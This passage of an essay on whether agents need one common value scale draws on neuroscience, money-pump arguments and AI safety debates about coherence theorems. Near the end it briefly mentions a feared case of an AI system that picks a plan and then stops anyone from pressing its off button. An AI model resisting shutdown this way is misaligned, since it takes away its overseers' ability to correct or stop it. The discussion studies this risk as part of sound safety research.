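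Policy learning lets an agent choose without a common scale, but the agent still needs one to learn. The critic subtracts expected reward from received reward, so both must be in the same unit. If some levers gave hay and others water, the agent would need to convert both into amounts of reward before the actor could learn from them. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement-learning models presuppose a common currency for rewards, but note that these models need not make it transitive or consistent.

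Habits may be an exception. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. In one part of the *striatum*, a deep brain region that helps select actions, dopamine signalled how unexpected a movement was, regardless of its reward. This signal strengthened the link between a sound and whichever movement the mice kept making in response. But the researchers found that it can't support learning from reward on its own. The mice needed ordinary reward signals to find the right movement, and the value-free signal then helped make it a habit.

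People can also use heuristics that avoid adding up values. With the *priority heuristic*, someone compares options on one attribute and moves to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. Hayden and Niv note that this rule explains the Allais choices and several intransitive ones. In experiments where people have to uncover information, they tend to look at one attribute for every option before looking at the next. This makes it less likely that they total each option's value before comparing options, but they could still be adding up the differences between options across attributes.

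Hayden and Niv draw a comparison with a swarm of bees looking for a home. Possible sites differ in about 20 respects, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks three or four of them, not very accurately, and signals to the others how good the site seems. The sites then compete for supporters, and a site with more supporters attracts still more. The number of supporters correlates with the worth of a site, even though no bee has calculated that worth. The swarm chooses without a full valuation, but it still relies partly on a common dimension, because each scout sums up what it found in one signal of quality.

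### Take it or leave it

Foraging animals often meet one item at a time and have to decide whether to take it or move on. In 2011 Alex Kacelnik, Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that starlings use the same mechanism when two options appear together. In their account, each option separately sets off a process that leads to a peck, and the bird takes the option whose process finishes first.

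Suppose a goat takes 2 or 4 seconds to accept hay when offered only hay, and 1 or 3 seconds to accept water when offered only water, with equal chances in each case. If both processes run independently, the four combinations of times are equally likely.

| Hay | Water | Goat takes | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Water | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | Hay | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | Water | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | Water | 3 |

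The goat takes water 75% of the time, although it never compares water with hay. It decides in 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for hay alone and 2 seconds for water alone. If it had to compare them, we would expect choosing to take longer than accepting either one alone. Starlings did not take longer with two options than with one, and how quickly they accepted each option alone predicted which one they chose.

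This process puts hay and water on one dimension, time, because the goat takes whichever has the shorter delay. But no part of the goat has to measure both delays. The goat might still need a common standard earlier, when it decides whether to accept an item at all. If it rejects hay whenever it could expect something better by moving on, it needs some way to compare hay with everything else it might find.

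The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a model of the brain that combines accept-or-reject choice with an explicit common scale. Many "thought assessors" learn to predict different things, such as whether the body will soon need to salivate or release stress hormones. Older parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus, combine these predictions with other information into one number, *valence*. A thought with positive valence tends to stay, and if it is a plan, the animal tends to act on it. A thought with negative valence gives way to another.

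In Byrnes's model, a goat can decide to walk to the water without comparing water with hay. It thinks of walking there, and goes if the thought of relief outweighs the thought of the dog beside the trough. It keeps a thought if the thought's valence is above zero and drops it otherwise. However, relief and the dog must still be weighed on a common scale, because one raises the valence and the other lowers it. The model is a hypothesis that brings together many findings, so it illustrates how one scale could work more than it shows that the brain has one.

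### A value that depends on its neighbours

Hayden and Niv's strongest neural evidence is that some signals change with the alternatives. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found orbitofrontal neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This seems to contradict Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's finding that a neuron's response to a juice usually stays the same when the other juice changes.

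Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of rewards for a block of trials, while Padoa-Schioppa and Assad varied the pairs from trial to trial. In 2009 Padoa-Schioppa reported that orbitofrontal neurons adapt to the range of values available in a session, responding less to each extra drop of juice when the range is wide. A neuron's response to a reward might therefore stay the same when the menu changes between trials but adapt when the range of values changes between sessions.

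Relative signals occur elsewhere in the brain too. *Ventral pallidum encodes relative reward value* compares neural activity in two reward regions, the ventral pallidum and the nucleus accumbens, in rats given sugar or maltodextrin, a carbohydrate with the same number of calories. The rats preferred sugar and couldn't tell which they would get until it arrived. Neurons in the ventral pallidum signalled relative value earlier and more robustly than those in the nucleus accumbens.

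Hayden and Niv argue that a relative signal must come after a comparison, so it can't be what the brain compares. But there is a simple way for values to become relative before the agent chooses. In *divisive normalization*, which neuroscientists first used to explain vision, each neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the total input to its neighbours. For *n* options,

*R*ᵢ = *K* × *V*ᵢ / (σ + *V*₁ + … + *V*ₙ),

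where *V*ᵢ is the worth of option *i*, *R*ᵢ is the firing rate for it, *K* is the highest possible rate and σ is a constant. Suppose *K* is 100 and σ is 2.

| Option | Worth | Firing rate when only A and B are available | Firing rate when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| C | 5 | – | 20 |

Adding C lowers the response to A from 50 to 40, although A is worth 10 in both cases. The response to A is still larger than the response to B, because the formula divides both values by the same number, but the gap between the responses shrinks from 10 to 8. If each response also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 8, the response to A exceeds the response to B 81% of the time without C and 76% of the time with it. C therefore makes the agent more likely to confuse A and B, even if the agent never chooses C.

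The original values may still be recoverable from the firing rates. With all three options, the rates add up to 92. If *S* is the total worth, then 92 = 100*S*/(2 + *S*), so *S* is 23, and A's share of the total gives it a worth of 10 again. But this calculation is very sensitive to noise. If the rates added up to 91, the total worth would come out at about 20, and if they added up to 93, at about 27. Relative firing rates are therefore compatible with a real underlying scale, but other parts of the brain may be unable to recover it.

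In 2013, Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Glimcher tested the formula's prediction about mistakes. They reported that monkeys and people became worse at choosing between the two best options as the value of a third option rose. The people chose among snacks, after bidding on each one to show how much it was worth to them.

In 2020 Sebastian Gluth and colleagues failed to replicate the human result in two preregistered experiments, one of them a direct replication. They did find that people looked more at a third option when it was more valuable, and proposed that value affects choice by drawing attention. Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied the same year that the data still supported normalization. The effect on people's choices is thus uncertain, regardless of whether normalization occurs in neurons.

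Normalization also wouldn't fully explain the decoy effect. Dividing every option's value by the same number can bring the choice between A and B closer to even, but it can't make B the favourite. The effect of the division doesn't depend on which of the two is clearly better than the decoy, either.

### Preferring the worse option

The effects of context are easier to see when people learn about options in one setting and choose between them in another. Hayden and Niv describe a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options was more likely to win money and, separately, which of two others was less likely to lose money. Later they chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one. They tended to take the option that sometimes lost money over the one that sometimes won it.

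In 2021 Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri reported a similar result without losses. The options had a 75% or 25% chance of winning points, with 10 points at stake in one setting and 1 point in another.

| Option | Average points | Average divided by the prize in its setting |
|---|---|---|
| Better, 10-point setting | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse, 10-point setting | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Better, 1-point setting | 0.75 | 0.75 |
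| Worse, 1-point setting | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When people later chose between an option worth 2.5 points on average and one worth 0.75, many preferred the one worth 0.75, which had been the better option in the context where they learned about it. These mistakes were more common when the original learning had been easier, so people were probably not just confused.

One explanation is *range adaptation*. If people record each result as

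(result − worst possible result) / (best possible result − worst possible result),

then winning 10 points in one setting and winning 1 point in the other both count as 1. People would learn the values in the last column of the table. This makes it just as easy to tell the options apart in the 1-point setting as in the 10-point one, but the values mislead people who carry them from one setting to the other.

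Hayden and Niv think the 2015 result favours policy learning. A person who has learned to favour the better losing option and avoid the worse winning one may carry those tendencies into a new choice, without having assigned a value to either option. The result does count against the idea that people simply learned each option's average payoff. But range adaptation can also explain it, because losing nothing, the best outcome in the losing setting, is scaled to 1.

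Settings with three options can help distinguish the explanations. Under range adaptation, an option halfway between the best and the worst should have a value of about one half, but an agent that learned only which action to take might ignore the middle and worst options equally. In 2023, Bavard and Palminteri used settings with two and three options, and their results contradicted divisive normalization and supported range adaptation, although people seemed to value the middle options less than the simple formula implies.

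These people's values seem to have had a separate zero and unit for each setting, like the goat's values when hungry and when thirsty. The people probably had something like values in their heads, but they went wrong by comparing numbers from two scales as if the numbers were on the same scale.

### Where several signals become one

An agent that learns from many kinds of reward has to combine them somewhere. In the traditional theory of dopamine, every dopamine neuron broadcasts the same prediction error, a single number for the whole brain. One reason to expect a single number is much like Shizgal and Conover's argument for a common scale.

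Individual dopamine neurons don't all behave this way. In one task, mice run through a virtual maze with towers on both sides and get a reward for turning towards the side that had more. While they run, some neurons respond to towers on one side, and others to the mouse's position or the direction it is facing. When the reward arrives, most of the neurons respond in much the same way.

Neuroscientists can explain both findings if each neuron signals the part of the prediction error that comes from one feature of the situation. Suppose a thirsty goat values the sight of a trough at 3 and the bark of a dog at −2, so both together are worth 1. The goat then drinks, which gives a reward of 4, and it no longer sees the trough or hears the dog. If future rewards count in full, each neuron's part of the error is its share of the reward plus the change in its feature's value.

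| Moment | Trough channel | Dog channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trough appears and the dog barks | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| The goat drinks | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |

The sums equal the prediction errors of the traditional theory. The value of the situation rises from 0 to 1, and the goat then receives 4 when it expected 1. A researcher who recorded only from the trough neurons would get different results.

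The maze recordings support one prediction of this account. A left tower makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly if the left side has had more towers so far, and less likely if it has had fewer. Neurons that respond to towers on one side respond more strongly when that side has had more, so they seem to signal a change in expected reward as well as the tower itself.

The separate errors may combine into one quantity only after the neurons release dopamine. Each dopamine axon branches over a large area of the striatum, and the dopamine it releases spreads beyond the nearest connections. If signals from different neurons mix there, their sum could affect learning even though no single neuron carries it.

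In 2025 Paul Masset, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates. An agent that added together values discounted at fast and slow rates could reverse its ranking of two rewards as they got closer, even though it gave each option a single total at any one time.

Splitting the prediction error by feature doesn't explain how the goat weighs food against water, because the reward of 4 enters every channel already in a common unit. The reward bases model instead keeps food and water separate until the animal chooses.

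A computer simulation of the maze task also separates learning from choosing. The simulated agent has a critic, which adds up feature values to make a single prediction of reward, and an actor, which picks left, right or forward according to learned tendencies. The agent uses the prediction to train the actor, but it never calculates a value for each direction when choosing.

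## Can an agent without one complete ranking be exploited?

In a 1955 example by Davidson, Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey, a university offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because each higher rank costs her only $500 a year. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because she thinks $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

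Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells a version in which a corrupt dean makes her pay for every change of contract. If he charges a penny each time, her preferences take her round the cycle:

| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship | Assistant professorship | 1 cent |
| 2 | Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | 2 cents |
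| 3 | Associate professorship | Full professorship | 3 cents |

She ends up with the contract she started with, three cents poorer, and the dean can begin again.

This works only if she acts on each preference without looking ahead to the next offer. The dean has to be there to make the offers in the right order. Each preference must also be worth a penny to her, and her preferences must stay the same throughout.

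### Paying to be left alone

Suppose the candidate knows that the dean will make these three offers and no more. She can then use *backward induction*, working out what she would do last and reasoning back from there. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship less three cents. She prefers the assistant professorship less one cent, so she would refuse the second offer. She would therefore pay one cent to accept the first offer and then stop, because she prefers the assistant professorship less one cent to the full professorship.

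Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a series of offers that exploits her even if she looks ahead. She holds the full professorship, and the offers stop as soon as she accepts one.

1. She can pay a penny to keep the full professorship.
2. If she refuses, she can swap it for the associate professorship for free.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for the assistant professorship for free.

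She would accept the third offer, so the second is a choice between associate and assistant professor, and she would accept that offer too. The first is then a choice between the full professorship less a penny and the associate professorship. She pays the penny, although she could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Backward induction often assumes that people will choose rationally even after they have made a mistake, which is doubtful. The argument for this series only assumes that she will choose rationally, and trust herself to do so, until she makes a mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without having made one. She would accept it, so refusing the second offer was a mistake after all. The same reasoning then shows that refusing the first was a mistake.

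The dean can also charge much more by adding more offers before these. The agent prefers the assistant professorship for two cents to the full professorship for one cent, the associate professorship for three cents to the assistant professorship for two, and the full professorship for four cents to the associate professorship for three. If her preferences stay the same however much she pays, the dean can start the series with a price of over a million dollars, and she will pay it.

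The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed that people with cyclic preferences could defend themselves by refusing, where possible, any step that might lead to a result they would never have picked from the full list of options at the start. The candidate would not have picked the full professorship less a penny when she could have had it for free, so she would refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson replies with a series of offers that involves chance. Suppose a die decides which contract she gets, with equal chances of each. Before the roll, the dean offers to leave her alone for a penny. If she refuses, then after the roll he will offer her the contract she prefers to the one she got, for two cents. She would accept however the die lands, so refusing gives her an equal chance of each contract less two cents, which is worse than the same chances less a penny. She would not have picked either option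 at the start, so Ahmed's rule can't exclude both, and she pays the penny.

Critics also object that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems to trap even someone who prefers more money to less. Each offer adds to what she has, but if she accepts every one, she must return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson answers that she can't be rationally required to accept them all. If she expected to accept all the later offers, she would know that accepting the first would lose her money, so she would refuse it.

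### Swapping jobs she has not ranked

The woman choosing between law and music prefers law job A+ to law job A and has not ranked music job B against either, so her preferences contain no cycle that a dean could exploit.

Suppose she holds A+, and a trader offers her B for it and then A for B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B or B to A, so her preferences permit both swaps. But together they leave her with A, a job she likes less than A+. Chang described a pump of this kind in 1997.

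The candidate with the cycle would be acting against her own preferences if she refused the dean's offers, but this woman's preferences don't require either swap, so she could refuse at either point. If she tossed a coin each time, she would keep A+ half the time and end up with B a quarter of the time and A a quarter of the time. The trader can't count on a profit, because he may only get to swap B for her A+.

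In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that removes the risk of exploitation: the agent never takes an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she swaps A+ for B, she cannot then swap B for A, because A is worse than the A+ she turned down. She ends up with A+ or B.

Thornley also argued that the rule never requires her to act against her preferences. Suppose she has turned down X and can now have Y or Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so she would not have turned X down if she had looked ahead. The argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can reason backwards from them. If she doesn't know the offers in advance, her loss may be due to ignorance rather than a fault in her preferences.

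Her choices still don't fit one ranking of the jobs. She sometimes swaps A+ for B when she starts with A+, and sometimes swaps B for A when she starts with B. Someone with a complete ranking who was willing to make both swaps would have to find A at least as good as A+, but she prefers A+. She avoids trading A+ for A by not making both swaps in the same series.

### Is there a theorem against gaps?

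Thornley proposed his rule in a dispute about advanced AI. Many AI safety researchers had argued that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks following a *dominated strategy*. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. The researchers reasoned that a sufficiently advanced AI system would avoid such strategies, so it would maximise expected utility.

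Thornley checked the theorems that these researchers cited and argued that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover what happens to an agent whose preferences break the theorem's conditions, and neither does Savage's, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. *Dutch book* arguments do show that someone can lose money for certain, but only because their degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

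The *complete class theorem* comes closer. Under this theorem, a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to the woman with the three jobs.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that money pumps could supply the missing assumptions. He said he could charge anyone with cyclic preferences a penny per trade. If an agent had not ranked two goods, Yudkowsky could swap them in whichever direction completed a cycle, and the agent would have no reason to object.

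Thornley answered that the penny pump supports only *acyclicity*, the condition that strict preferences never form a loop. Transitivity requires more, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has not ranked A and C has acyclic preferences that are not transitive. When offered swaps of unranked goods, she can follow Thornley's rule, which gives her a reason to refuse the swap that would complete a loss.

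Another participant in the debate suggested a money pump for this person too. An exploiter offers her a choice between A and C. If she picks C, the exploiter charges her a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A, leaving her with A less two cents. Thornley replied that someone who looks ahead would foresee this and take A at the start.

If she were instead indifferent between A and C, she would prefer C plus a penny to A. A trader could then charge her two cents to move from C to A and pay her only one to move back. Thornley accepted that this argument rules out intransitive preferences that involve indifference, but not those that involve a gap.

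Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent with incomplete preferences that is not dominated. Without one, he suggested, one might as well say that a rock escapes domination because it has no preferences. Thornley thought the comparison failed because one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Another participant thought that an agent with one gap in its preferences would behave almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed about that case, but pointed out that an agent could have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies.

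### A proof that the rule works

Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it also never chooses to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

Caution alone doesn't make an agent opportunistic. Suppose the woman holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+. If she always refuses to give up a job for one she hasn't ranked against it, she will keep A and miss A+. Under Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, she compares whole plans. She can keep A, swap it for B and stop, or swap it for B and then swap B for A+. The last plan is better than keeping A, so she rules out keeping A and can choose either of the others. As she goes along, she also rules out any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier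 point.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic when it knows what each choice leads to, and extends the result to uncertainty. If the agent picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof assumes that the chance of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent uses backward induction.

These proofs need only assume that a chain of "at least as good as" comparisons never leads back to its starting option if any comparison in it is a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity. It excludes someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, while allowing someone with the same two preferences who hasn't ranked A against C.

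### Should it matter what she turned down?

Gustafsson's book argues against rules of this type, though he wrote it before Thornley and Petersen proposed theirs. He thinks a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. Once the woman has swapped A+ for B, she can no longer have A+, so in his view its loss should not affect her next choice. If B was no better than A before the swap, he sees no reason why taking A now would be irrational.

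He agrees that swapping A+ for B and then B for A is a mistake, but thinks the mistake was the first swap. By giving up A+, the agent risked ending up with A and could not end up with anything she preferred to A+. He therefore proposes a requirement of precaution, under which she must keep A+, and this blocks the simple pump.

Precaution then makes her vulnerable to a different series of offers. Suppose she holds A, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

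1. She can pay a penny to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can pay two cents to keep A.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for B.
4. If she refuses that too, she can swap A for B less a penny.

At the fourth offer, she might keep A or take B less a penny, because she has not ranked them. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with something worse than B, and with nothing she prefers to B, so she takes B as a precaution. The second offer is then a choice between A less two cents and B, which she also hasn't ranked, so she might take either. If she refuses the first offer, she could end up with A less two cents and can't get anything she prefers to A less a penny, so she accepts it and pays a penny for the job she already had.

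Thornley's rule would save her the penny. After refusing to pay one cent, she would never pay two, and after refusing B, she would never accept B less a penny. She can therefore refuse the first offer and will still end up with A or B for free.

Whether this argument shows that gaps are irrational therefore depends on whether a rational agent may follow such a rule. Gustafsson considers several ways of sticking to a plan.

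- She could follow the plan even when she would prefer to do something else. He thinks it is irrational to act against one's own preferences in this way.
- She could change her preferences to fit the plan. He thinks this would concede that her original preferences were at fault.
- She could care about not being exploited, for its own sake. He thinks this would be caring about a sunk cost.

Rabinowicz's approach is the closest to Thornley's rule. Under it, the agent follows a plan as long as she doesn't prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson accepts that his money pump would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. Her only reason for not planning to take B less a penny was presumably that she could have had B, which is no longer available at the fourth offer.

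But the woman can follow the rule without thinking that rationality requires it. On Gustafsson's own account, it isn't irrational for her to keep A at the fourth offer. If she knows that she always keeps it, she doesn't seem to need to guard against doing something else.

Gustafsson replies that she must be cautious even if she is certain what she will do. Suppose she swapped A+ for B and then B for A. That sequence would be irrational, so one of the two choices must be irrational too, and he has argued that it can't be the second. Whether the first swap is rational can't depend on what she actually does later, so it is irrational even if she then keeps B.

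This reply is less convincing than his money pump against cyclic preferences. Suppose she had good reason to be sure she would keep B, and then took A after all. When she gave up A+, she seems to have been wrong about herself but not irrational. Rabinowicz suggested a similar case, in which the agent wrongly expects to choose B. Gustafsson responds that a ban on a whole sequence would be useless if it never ruled out a choice at any particular moment. Thornley's rule does forbid one such choice, swapping B for A, but only by taking into account that she gave up A+.

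Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley mainly asks what advanced AI systems will be like. Even if nothing requires an agent to follow the rule, someone could build an agent that follows it. The answer also affects Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence, because both assume that preferences are complete.

### A reason to settle on one ranking

An agent that can avoid losses might still gain by completing its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue this in *Why Not Subagents?*, using an example about pizza. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow dominated strategies, but another researcher changed his mind.

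In the example, John and David share a pizza, and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Pizza | Worth to David | Worth to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have not ranked anchovy against either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both could do better if each gave up his veto, because some of their mushroom pizzas would in effect become pepperoni.

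The bargain has to be balanced. Suppose that over 100 evenings, John and David are offered anchovy in place of a mushroom pizza 25 times, and pepperoni in place of an anchovy pizza 75 times. If both gave up their vetoes, David would lose too many anchovy pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. Here John could always give up his veto, while David gave up his with probability one-third.

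| Arrangement | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Under the random contract, they expect as many anchovy pizzas as before, but with 25 pepperoni pizzas in place of 25 mushroom ones, so both are better off on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit to more complete ones, and will tend to do so until a single utility function describes it.

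They acknowledge several problems with the argument. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. They might want to accept a pizza they don't like to exchange it for a better one later. Their views about which pizzas are worth having could change as they learn more about the offers, and they might disagree about which offers are likely.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that it covers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. Under this rule, the agent turns down an offer whenever any of its utility functions ranks the offer below what it has. He accepted that the rule can lead to dominated strategies. It would make the woman who holds A refuse B and so miss A+. But she could instead plan ahead, as Petersen's rule requires, and reach A+ without first deciding how B compares with A.

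Wentworth doubts that this difference matters much. In his view, an agent that follows Petersen's rule fills in all the gaps in its preferences at once by picking a plan at the start, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

Petersen replies that we should ask which plans the agent could have picked. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards either. Once it sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will reach the hay, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay to water.

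Which of them is right depends partly on how one wants to use the gaps. Thornley wanted to use the gaps to design an AI system that would let people shut it down. Wentworth fears that if such a system picked a plan in which nobody presses its off button, it would then prevent anyone from pressing it. For Thornley's purpose, what the system does after picking a plan matters more than which other plans it could have picked.

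Petersen also studies an agent that faces choices it had not foreseen. If the new choices involve only options it already knew about, all the gaps in its ranking remain. If new options appear, some gaps may be filled. Suppose the woman gave up A+ for B, and then A unexpectedly became available. Under the rule, she would have to keep B, as if she ranked it above A. But if she ranks no job above A+ or B, she can still choose freely whenever those two are the options.

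Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps can be filled this way, but the proof assumes that comparability is transitive. The woman's preferences might well violate this assumption. If a law job were good enough that she preferred it to B, she could compare it with both A and B, although she can't compare A and B with each other.

### Would an advanced AI system avoid exploitation?

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2025) examines the argument that AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans will act as if they maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would be open to exploitation. According to a summary by Riley Harris, the argument would let us predict what such systems do if they will avoid exploitation, if avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and if we can predict the behaviour of agents that do so. Bales rejects all three claims. He recommends using several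 different models of advanced AI, and thinks it is sometimes more useful to ask what goals a system is likely to have than to model how it makes decisions.

The claim that AI systems will avoid exploitation needs evidence about the offers they will actually face. A system with cyclic preferences may rarely meet a trader who knows about the cycle and can make the right offers in the right order. If it loses only a penny each time, its designers may have little reason to remove the cycle, and training may exert little pressure to remove it.

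Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how often this happens. He holds that whether someone is rational can't depend on which offers they happen to get, so one possible series of offers is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational. For the same reason, he isn't troubled by a 2016 finding by Hal Arkes and colleagues that people don't let others pump them continuously. If they escape by changing their preferences, he says, they have learned the lesson of the argument. But the candidate could also escape by refusing to deal with the dean, and her preferences would still form a cycle.

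### What would a successful pump prove?

If all of Gustafsson's pumps work, the candidate's preferences among the three contracts must be consistent with one another while she is dealing with the dean. Gustafsson specifies that the candidate's preferences stay the same during the series, and says there seems to be nothing irrational about revising them. So the diner who goes from lamb to ice cream to coffee has not been exploited, even if she pays for each course.

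His principle about luck extends the result to any options that someone could offer in a single series. Some options can't appear in the same series, such as Maurice's going mountaineering and his staying home after turning down Rome. Gustafsson solves this by redescribing the second as "staying home without being a coward", which someone could offer Maurice as an alternative to mountaineering. But like Broome's rule, the redescription depends on a judgment about what Maurice may rationally care about, which the pump argument can't justify.

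The money pumps against cycles and gaps would establish only a ranking. To get meaningful distances between options, Gustafsson needs further arguments for independence and continuity, and he describes the one for continuity as only almost a money-pump argument. The pumps also don't establish what the ranking must be about. An agent could consistently prefer a smaller profit made honestly to a larger one made by fraud, even if someone looking only at its bank balance thought it was giving up money for nothing.

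The pumps give an agent even less reason to make her choices consistent with each other when no trade connects them. Suppose the candidate has separate offers of part-time work from two universities, and prefers a higher rank at one and a higher salary at the other. Each dean could try every series of offers available at his own university and find no cycle or gap in her preferences. To exploit the difference between her preferences, someone would have to make her offers that involve both jobs.

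## When must separate decisions share one rate of exchange?

An agent can lose by making separate decisions inconsistently, even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose a hospital spends $10 million to save one life in its transplant department but refuses to spend $10 million to save five lives in its emergency department. Moving the money would save four more people at the same cost.

This is probably the strongest argument for using one scale across decisions, because the loss occurs even if no trader runs a money pump. *Why you must maximize expected utility* similarly argues that an agent whose choice at 12:01 depends on which options it had at 11:59 may never fall for a money pump, but isn't steering the future in a consistent direction.

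### A price for a life

AI researchers know the hospital argument best from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His hospital administrator, Robert, comes from an experiment in which people read that Robert could spend $1 million on a liver for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most were angry with him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky points out that those other needs include saving lives.

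In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has $100 million and a long list of options. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people, while teaching nurses better hygiene costs $10,000 and saves 100. Robert wants to save as many people as possible and doesn't care about money. If he can't save more people by moving money between options, he behaves as if he had put a price on a life. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more.

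This claim describes the pattern of Robert's spending. If he funds every option below $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, then rates of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. He may never think of a number, and may just rearrange the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else.

Economists use the same reasoning when they say that a budget is well spent only if the last dollar does as much good in every use. Suppose *x* million dollars saves 6√*x* people in the transplant department, and *y* million saves 8√*y* in the emergency department. An extra million then saves about 3/√*x* people in transplants and 4/√*y* in emergencies. The hospital saves the most people when these are equal.

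| Budget | Transplants | Emergencies | People saved | Cost of saving one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $9 million | $16 million | 50 | $1 million |
| $100 million | $36 million | $64 million | 100 | $2 million |

Both departments put the same price on a life under any given budget, but that price doubles when the budget quadruples. A hospital that paid $2 million to save someone last year and refuses to pay that much this year may simply have less money.

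The argument also requires options that are small compared with the budget. Suppose a hospital has $10 million and three possible projects. One costs $6 million and saves 12 people, and the other two cost $5 million each and save nine people each. The hospital should fund the two smaller projects, which together save 18 people. But it then rejects a project that costs $500,000 per life and accepts two that cost about $556,000 per life, so no single price fits its choices. If it could fund part of a project, it would save about 19 people by funding the $6 million project and four-fifths of a $5 million one.

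### Two kinds of good

Robert might think that saving one child is worth as much as saving several old people. We can then no longer criticise him just for saving fewer people than he could, but he can still waste money. Yudkowsky illustrates this with fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing, however much she likes oranges.

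In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice gave four apples for each orange she bought and got two or three apples for each orange she sold. He claims that whenever no consistent relative values fit someone's trades, they could have rearranged the trades to get more. He describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

A theorem of this type does exist. Call an outcome *efficient* if no other feasible outcome does better on one of the agent's goals without doing worse on another. Call the set of feasible outcomes *convex* if it contains every average of any two of its members. If the set is convex, every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of the goals,

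*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ,

where *g*ᵢ is the score on goal *i*, none of the weights is negative and at least one is above zero.

With two goals, a graph shows why. We can plot each outcome as a point, with its score on one goal on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. Any point higher on both goals than an efficient outcome must lie outside the feasible region. Since a convex region has no dents, we can draw a straight line through the efficient point with the whole region on one side and all those better points on the other. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights.

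*A fungibility theorem*, an online post that credits the argument to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, applies this result to a whole life. Suppose you care about your own welfare, your family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, and can put a number on each. A *policy* is a rule for what you will do after every possible series of observations. If you tossed a coin today to choose between two policies, your expected score on each goal would be the average of their expected scores, so the set of expected scores is convex. If your policy doesn't maximise any weighted sum of your goals, another policy gives you more of something you care about and no less of anything else.

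This argument assumes that you can commit yourself to a policy and have unlimited time to work one out. It also doesn't determine which weights to use. Each efficient policy has its own weights, and someone who hasn't ranked her goals against each other could choose any of those policies without waste.

### Weights that change from day to day
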